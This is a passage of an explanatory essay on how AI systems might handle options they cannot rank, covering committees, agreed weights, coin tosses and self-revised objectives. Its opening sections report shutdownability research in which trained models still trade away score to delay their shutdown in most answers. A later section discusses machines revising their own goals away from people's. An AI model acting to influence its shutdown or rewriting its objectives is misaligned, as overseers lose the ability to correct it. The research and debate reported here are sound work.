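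They define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it would always choose it over the other, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. To produce random choices between lengths, they run the agent through the same small grid many times and reduce the reward for lengths that have come up often. In run *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

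where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *n* is how often the agent has already had a run of that length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The term (*i* − 1)/*k* is how often each length would have come up if they had all been equally common.

For example, suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has made its first two runs long. Its reward in the third run is multiplied by 0.9 if it makes that run long too, and by about 1.11 if it makes it short. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose between the two lengths at random with equal probability, and then collect as much as it can given the length it chose.

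In Thornley and colleagues' main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. Agents with an ordinary reward almost always pressed the button and took the most valuable coin. The specially trained agents pressed it about half the time, and took the best coin they could reach in either case. The entropy of the choice of length, a measure of its randomness, was 0.99 bits for the specially trained agents and 0.20 for the ordinary ones. The specially trained agents collected 90 percent of the value available in a run of the chosen length, compared with 94 percent for the ordinary agents.

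Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger agents and to language models. They later found that some of their language-model results came partly from the order of the options. A model that always picks the first option will seem to choose at random if the order keeps changing. The paper's October 2026 update reports new experiments with the order randomised, in which four language models chose when to be shut down and what quality of work to deliver. On unfamiliar tasks, the entropy of their choice of shutdown time was between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 after ordinary training. Almost all of the randomness remained when the order was fixed, and the models still nearly always delivered the better work.

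### A gap or only randomness?

An indifferent agent would also choose at random, so entropy alone can't show that these agents have gaps. Thornley and colleagues use a small improvement argument to rule out indifference. Their agents chose at random between a short run with a coin worth 1 and a long run with a coin worth 1, and still did so when the long run's coin was worth 2. But when both runs were long, they consistently preferred the more valuable coin. If indifference is transitive, the agents can't have been indifferent in both random choices.

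Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for each grid, so no single agent made all three choices. The later experiments come closer because they put the same agent or model through many tasks with different scores. But average entropy over many tasks doesn't show what one model does when one option in a fixed pair gets slightly better.

The choices could also be random because the training made the models noisier in general. The October update tested this by letting models give up some of their score to influence when they were shut down. In one example, a model can raise its chance of a late shutdown from 35 to 75 percent by doing worse work. Its score would fall from 3 to 1 if shutdown came early and from 9 to 7 if it came late, but its expected score would rise from 5.1 to 5.5. A model that doesn't care when it is shut down should refuse, because it would do worse work in either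 case.

Qwen3-14B, one of the four models, paid in 68 percent of its answers after the special training, compared with 87 percent after ordinary training. When the expected gain was smaller, it paid in 45 percent after the special training and 71 percent after ordinary training. Noise pushes a two-way choice towards 50 percent but not past it, so the fall to 45 percent is evidence that the special training did more than add noise. The models still chose sensibly in other cases, taking the action at least 95 percent of the time when it improved their work and at most 8 percent of the time when it lowered both the quality of their work and their expected score.

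Noise therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but the gap is far from complete. On the main test, all four models still gave something up to influence their shutdown in 66 to 93 percent of their answers, depending on the model. They may have something between a gap and a weakened preference for running longer.

The intended gap also differs from the client's because it has no limit. She prefers A once its salary score passes 12.5, but an agent that met the designers' condition perfectly would have no preference between run lengths, however much it could gain from one of them. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this makes agents less useful. A trained agent would press the button only half the time, even if a longer run let it collect a thousand times as many coins. It would still get a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares it only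 with the best run of the same length.

The October update acknowledges that its measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. It cites Thornley's argument that agents can still be useful in the real world, where they rarely choose an exact length with certainty, and leaves the experiment for later. The designers chose in advance which options the agent should leave unranked, so even if the argument succeeds, an agent trained this way would have a gap about its own shutdown but would be no better at noticing the client's gap between A and B.

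## What should a machine do with options it cannot rank?

Suppose engineers solve the identification problem, and a machine correctly finds that careers A and B are unranked for the client. If its only job is to give advice, it can tell her so. But a machine that hires people, drives a car or allocates organs has to act. It can ask a person, choose at random, apply a weight that people agreed on beforehand, or revise its own objectives until they favor one option.

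| Response | Speed | Who answers for the result | Does it treat like cases alike? | What remains arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a person | Slow | The person who chooses | Only if people follow earlier decisions | The selection, unless the person can create a reason for it |
| Choose at random | Fast | Whoever decided to use chance | It gives them the same chances but different results | Which option comes up |
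| Apply an agreed weight | Fast | The people who agreed on it | Yes | The choice of that weight over its neighbours |
| Revise its own objectives | Depends on how it deliberates | Unclear | Not if copies revise separately | The direction of the revision |

### Asking a committee

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang favours asking a person. Chang thinks it is too late to ban machines from making choices for people, as some technologists want, because algorithms already choose people's news and decide on their mortgages. Chang argues that engineers should instead build machines that recognise hard choices. In a passage Wang quotes, Chang says a machine facing one should "halt its processing and await human input".

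Chang's framework for building such machines, the *Parity Model*, uses recruitment as its main example. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a system that applies the employer's criteria by itself until it reaches a hard choice. It then prompts the hiring committee to say which values matter most, and the answer affects both the outcome and the algorithm's later behaviour.

Suppose a firm cares about productivity and reliability, and its committee accepts any weight on productivity from 0.4 to 0.6. Ana scores 8 on productivity and 5 on reliability, and Ben scores 5 and 8. Ana leads by 0.6 points at the top of the range and trails by the same amount at the bottom, so the system flags the pair.

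The committee might now commit to reliability, because it wants customers to be able to count on the firm, and hire Ben for that reason. Or it might merely select Ben because the meeting has run late and somebody suggested him. The system should respond differently in each case. If the committee committed to reliability, the system could lower the top of its range from 0.6 to, say, 0.48. Applicants with Ben's scores would then beat applicants with Ana's at every weight in the range, so the system would no longer need to ask. If the committee merely selected Ben, it took no position on reliability, so the system should leave the range alone and ask again next time.

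The system therefore has to record both whom the committee hired and whether it committed. The second is hard to record accurately. Chang allows that people can commit without realising it, so the members may not know what to report. One member may also commit to reliability while the other two only want the meeting to end.

Wang objects that Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, when no current machine responds to reasons. Wang thinks it is more productive to start from how machines actually choose. But the system doesn't have to respond to reasons to detect when the committee's reasons favour neither candidate.

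Chang leads the project with the roboticist Nick Hawes, and the team includes an engineer from Dyson, a researcher from Google DeepMind and the logician Kit Fine. In the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, Hawes says that people already ask AI systems for help with life-changing decisions, although nobody designed those systems to engage with the nuances. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the project among 20 chosen from more than 300 applications for seed grants of up to £200,000. The project was to last one year and use simplified "toy" models, and the team does not appear to have published any results.

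The team is also prototyping an app for individuals. A user describes a choice, and the app works out whether it is hard, reviews the values at stake and tries to draw out a commitment that would resolve it. The client might find this useful, but the app relies on language models. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) points to evidence that they mirror their users' preferences too readily, and warns that a confident answer can cut short a person's own deliberation. If the client mentioned money first, the app might nudge her into committing to salary. She might not notice, because people sometimes give higher ratings to conversations that take decisions away from them.

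### Would a predicted commitment do?

After watching the committee for years, the system might be able to predict that the committee would commit to reliability. It could then hire Ben without calling a meeting. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports Chang's answer from a February 2025 talk, which is that a commitment makes an option more valuable. Until the committee commits, it has no more reason to hire Ben than Ana, however predictable the commitment may be. Similarly, if you correctly predict that a friend will promise to lend you money, the friend doesn't owe you the loan until they make the promise.

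Chang concludes that a machine that acted on predicted commitments would become misaligned with people's values. The firm might favour reliability for years even though nobody there had decided that it should.

This argument assumes that commitments can create reasons, which is doubtful. If they can't, the firm loses little by relying on an accurate prediction, since both candidates are reasonable choices and the committee gets the one it would have chosen. Chang has another argument that doesn't need this assumption. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she compares such a machine to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor and live in a particular city. Their choices may be good, but a child who followed all of them would become the person the parents wanted.

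Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, extends this thought to companies and societies, and argues that a company that lets an algorithm choose between teamwork and individual efficiency gives up the power to decide what kind of company it is. Vikram Bhargava, quoted in *The value of human choice in HR decisions* (2023), thinks people create something of ethical value by choosing whom to work with, and that managers would put this value at risk by leaving the choice to an algorithm, however well it predicts performance. But this objection also applies to easy hiring decisions, so it doesn't explain why unranked candidates in particular need a committee.

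The arguments about identity are strongest when people choose for themselves, as the client does when she shapes her own career. But a committee filling its two-hundredth warehouse job is mostly shaping somebody else's life, and Ana may care more about having had a fair chance than about what the decision expressed.

### Can people commit on a machine's behalf?

Goodman concludes that hard choices limit which decisions AI may make. Some require people to commit to an understanding of what matters, as when an employer decides what counts as fair hiring. Delegating such a choice to AI, he writes, is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable". He thinks drifting into a choice without committing to it can also be seriously wrong when the stakes are high, and cites Hannah Arendt on people who went along with the Nazis without conviction.

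If a machine can't commit to a definition of fairness, nobody can delegate that commitment to it, so there is no such delegation to condemn. But an employer could let a machine apply a definition that no one has committed to, and this is presumably what Goodman finds unconscionable. His limit still leaves machines a lot to do. Once people have committed to a definition, he says, they can build it into an AI system, which could then apply it to thousands of candidates.

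Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, agree that robots can't create reasons by committing to an option, because a robot has no will to exercise and no personal autonomy that others should respect. But they doubt that people can commit in advance for a robot. If designers program it always to choose option P over option R, it no longer treats the choice as hard. The designers may also lack the authority to decide, just as someone who builds a faulty voting machine affects an election's result without exercising the citizens' right to vote. And the robot may face a new hard choice between P and an improved version of R.

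The hiring case suggests that the worry about new hard choices is only partly right. After the committee's commitment narrows the range to between 0.4 and 0.48, the system still can't rank Ben against an applicant who scores 9 on productivity and 5 on reliability, but it couldn't rank them before either. Narrowing a range never makes a ranked pair unranked, though moving it can. An applicant who scores 10 and 5 beats Ben at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 but loses to him at 0.3, so moving the range to between 0.3 and 0.5 would create a new hard choice. Chang's theory rules out that move, because commitments count only when a person's other reasons leave the options on a par.

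The point about authority is more serious. A committee can set policy for its own firm, but a carmaker's engineers have no obvious authority to make such a commitment for their customers, let alone for pedestrians. Letting each owner adjust the car's settings would help with the problem for customers, but Laitinen and Sahlgren note that other people affected by the car should perhaps have a say too.

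### When there is no time to ask

A delivery robot facing a hard choice could stop and phone its user, an option Laitinen and Sahlgren mention. The delay may be tolerable for a parcel, but a car driving at 50 kilometres an hour would travel more than 40 metres while a passenger spent three seconds reading a question.

Wang notes that driving may involve many hard choices, and that handing them all to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of automating the car. The same is probably true of algorithmic trading and of some medical and military systems. Wang therefore thinks it makes more sense to focus on recognising hard choices where decisions are neither very fast nor very frequent.

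Frequent questions cause trouble even when there is time to answer them. If the committee gets forty flagged pairs in an afternoon, it may well start taking the first name in each. Its review would then delay the choice but leave it to alphabetical order. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a trap in which policymakers add a person to make up for what an algorithm can't do, but write rules that rarely take into account how people and machines behave together.

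People can also decide before the machine starts, as the American lung committee did when it set its weights. A regulator could consult the public and fix one weight for comfort against progress, within the range that people find acceptable. The car would use that weight whenever the range left two routes unranked. This method is fast, it treats like cases alike, and the public can hold the regulator to account. The regulator would have no reason to prefer that weight to nearby ones, but people would have little reason to complain when the choice is between a slightly smoother and a slightly quicker way round a parked van.

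An early-stage military project may show whether hard choices can get more attention when time is short. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law, Goodman leads the project and Chang is involved. It aims to develop personalised algorithms that recognise the hard choices senior commanders face in war games and in the field, and help them decide based on their values. War games might let commanders make some commitments early. However, Laitinen and Sahlgren think that hard choices arise one at a time in particular circumstances, so a commitment made in an exercise might not settle a choice in battle.

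### Tossing a coin

A machine that chooses at random needs neither a committee nor an agreed weight. Chang thinks that how the options relate to each other can make tossing a coin permissible, which she calls "intrinsically" permissible. In her view this is always so when someone is uncertain which option is better, when the options are incomparable, or when their ranking is vague, but never when they are on a par.

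This rule would be hard to program. The client could make the same choices whether her careers are on a par, incomparable or vaguely ranked, so a machine that only observes her choices can't tell whether the rule allows it to toss a coin. The rule also seems to conflict with Chang's view that drifting is rational. If the committee may choose Ben without committing to anything, it is hard to see why it should be forbidden to choose him by tossing a coin.

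The restriction may matter less in practice than it seems. Chang contrasts intrinsic grounds with extrinsic ones, such as saving time. A car that randomised because it had no time to ask would have an extrinsic ground for doing so. Laitinen and Sahlgren also think it worth considering whether a robot could treat all the options in a hard choice as good enough, flip a coin and move on.

The machine has to choose at random among whole plans, though, rather than toss a coin for each part of a plan. As Wang explains, a self-driving car's planner selects a path at every time step. Suppose that passing an obstacle on the left and on the right are unranked, and that the planner tosses a coin at each of five steps. The chance that all five tosses agree is only 1 in 16, so the car will probably veer from one side to the other, which is worse than passing on either. It should toss once and stick to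 the result. Similarly, if the health ministry tossed a separate coin for each of its two regional programmes, it would have a 1 in 4 chance of funding only the south, the one plan it has reason to reject. It should choose at random among the other three plans.

Randomising has an advantage when many organisations use the same system. Suppose Ben competes with someone who has Ana's scores at each of ten firms. He loses every time if all ten give productivity a weight of 0.55, but if each firm tosses its own coin, his chance of losing every time is less than one in a thousand. *LLMs as Oracles* raises a similar concern about personal decisions, which may become more alike if many people consult the same few AI systems.

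Engineers would have to build in a coin toss, because language models rarely choose one themselves. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models the option of flipping a coin in moral dilemmas, and they almost never took it. A model's own pick can't replace a coin toss either, because the way the options are presented can bias it. Oh and Demberg, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that this had biased earlier results about models' moral judgements.

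Wang worries that randomising breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and what it does, and so partly frees the agent from responsibility. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that such gaps are sometimes welcome. A doctor who would otherwise have to choose which of two patients gets a kidney may well welcome one. But somebody still has to answer for the decision to flip a coin, and for the judgement that neither patient had a better claim.

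### Letting the system change its objectives

The remaining possibility is for the machine to deliberate until it forms a preference, as people do. Wang calls the difficulty of building such a machine the *Resolution Problem*. No one knows how to make a machine revise its objectives as people revise theirs. Some learning systems modify their own rewards to a limited extent, but Wang replies that people design, for their own purposes, the higher-level procedures that control those changes, whereas people usually don't revise their ends under anyone else's authority.

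A machine could easily be built to do a crude imitation: after considering the client's two careers, it could drop every salary weight below 0.52 and so come to prefer A. But it would need some basis for doing that rather than dropping every weight above 0.48 and preferring B. If it decided at random, its preference would in effect be the stored result of a coin toss. If it followed its designers' rule, it would be applying a standard set in advance, possibly one that nobody outside the company had agreed to.

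The client may have no better basis for changing in one direction than in the other. But she will live with the career, and if she comes to care more about money, a well-paid job will suit her better. Changing the machine's objectives doesn't change what suits her. She would still accept a weight of 0.4, and the machine would wrongly report that A was better for her.

Wang sees a reason to try such systems if some hard choices are unsuitable both for referring to a person and for picking at random. These might be too urgent to refer and too serious for a coin toss, although a publicly agreed weight would often settle them. Wang also argues that if people could ever hold a machine responsible for a hard choice, which most philosophers doubt, the machine would have to have resolved the choice itself.

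The main argument against letting a machine change its objectives is that it might come to pursue goals that conflict with people's. Resolving a hard choice requires only adjustments within limits, but Wang thinks there may be little separating that from full autonomy. Changing objectives would also make a machine's decisions harder to explain, and people may want to make some tradeoffs between values themselves. Wang does not reach an overall verdict.

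One simple limit on a machine with a range of weights is that it may drop weights but never add any. It would then never act against a preference that the client already had. But each hard choice it resolved would leave it with fewer weights, and after enough such choices it would have a nearly fixed exchange rate that no person had chosen. Copies of the machine that handled different cases first could end up with different rates.
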